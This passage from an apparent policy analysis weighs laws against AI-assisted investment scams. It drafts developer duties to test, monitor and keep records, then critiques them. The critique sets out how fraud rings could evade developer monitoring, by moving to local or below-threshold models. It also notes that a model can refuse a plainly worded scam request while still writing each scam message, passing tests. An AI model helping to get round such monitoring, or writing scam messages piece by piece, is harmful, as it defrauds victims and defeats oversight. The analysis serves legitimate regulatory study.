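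| Ban on AI persuasion | Carries on, or hires people | Up to about $5 million | Honest financial chatbots |
| Fraud law and developer duties | Gives up once cut off (*r* = 0) | $1.6 million | Some users' privacy |
| Fraud law and developer duties | Moves to a method half as good (*r* = 0.5) | $3.3 million | Some users' privacy |
| Fraud law and developer duties | Moves to one just as good (*r* = 1) | $5 million | Some users' privacy |

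The duties therefore help most when the ring has no good substitute. Given how well a laptop-sized model performed in experiments, *r* could be close to 1 for a skilled ring. It is probably lower for less skilled rings, which may struggle to set up their own model. Reports to banks could help in every case, because freezing an account stops the money whichever model wrote the messages.

### A draft law

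The combined rule could look like this in plain words:

1. **Fraud.** No one may get money from another person by lying about an investment, whatever tool they use.
2. **Covered companies.** Clauses 3 and 4 apply to any company that offers the public software able to hold a conversation on almost any subject, if more than a million people use it each month. The regulator must review this definition every two years and may widen it but not narrow it.
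3. **Testing and monitoring.** Before releasing a model, the company must test whether it will help to run an investment scam. After release, the company must look for linked accounts running the same scam, and close them.
4. **Records and reports.** The company must keep its test results, the payment details of business accounts, and a log of suspected scams and its response, all for two years. It must report any scam that has reached 100 people within three days. It need not keep ordinary conversations.
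5. **Deployers.** A business that builds a covered company's model into its own service must know who its business customers are and pass on complaints of fraud.
6. **Evasion.** If a company splits, renames or reroutes a service mainly to avoid these duties, they still apply.
7. **Missing records.** If a company can't produce a record it had to keep, a court will presume that it failed to monitor and that monitoring would have stopped the scam. The company may prove otherwise.

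Clause 2 describes what the software can do instead of using the term "AI", so it would still cover a new technique. It lets the regulator broaden its scope but not narrow it, because the Defense Department once narrowed a broad lending law. Clause 6 will need someone to enforce it, as similar clauses did in lending. Clause 7 stops a company from gaining by not looking for misuse. It concerns only the company's own duties and doesn't presume that the company took part in the fraud.

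### Attacking the draft

The ring can avoid monitoring by switching to a model on its own computer, which Clause 2 doesn't cover, or to a service with 900,000 users, which is below the limit. Lowering the limit would burden small companies. Developers of open-weight models couldn't comply with a monitoring duty, because they can't see how people use downloaded copies or take those copies back. Extending the duty to them would therefore amount to a ban on publishing such models, which many people use for research or to keep their data private.

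Clause 3 could undermine criminal prosecutions in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches its users' messages because a statute requires it to may count as acting for the government. A defendant could then ask a court to exclude the evidence it found. Federal law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. The draft could do the same, but it would then rely on companies to monitor voluntarily.

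The testing duty may achieve little, because a model can refuse a request to "help run an investment scam" and still write each friendly message the scam needs. A company could therefore pass the test every year while scam rings regularly used its service.

Clause 7's presumption that monitoring would have prevented every loss is too broad. In the worked example, a diligent company would still miss the ring for all ten weeks about 3% of the time, and about a third of the expected losses would happen before it acted. The presumption therefore overcharges the company by roughly half. A court could reduce damages to the share that monitoring normally prevents, if good figures for that share existed.

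The same clause encourages companies to hoard data. Clause 4 says they needn't keep ordinary conversations, but a cautious lawyer would advise keeping them anyway, in case they help to rebut the presumption. Promising to delete users' chats would look like a legal risk. Stored chats can leak, or be sold if the company goes bankrupt. A maximum storage period would help, as would a rule that only the listed records count.

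The clauses on covered companies are also more exposed to federal preemption than the fraud clause, because they single out one kind of software. Anthropic has proposed that any federal law on catastrophic AI risks should not preempt other state claims, but Congress may not agree.

Finally, the draft lets the regulator add new kinds of software to clause 2 but not new kinds of fraud, so a fraud ring could switch from fake investments to fake jobs and the developer would have no duty to look for it. Replacing "investment scam" with "fraud" throughout would fix that, but it wouldn't cover the Russian campaign, which promoted an institute and an index rather than a fake investment. To cover that campaign, the law would have to make companies look for political persuasion, and someone would have to decide which political messages count as manipulation.
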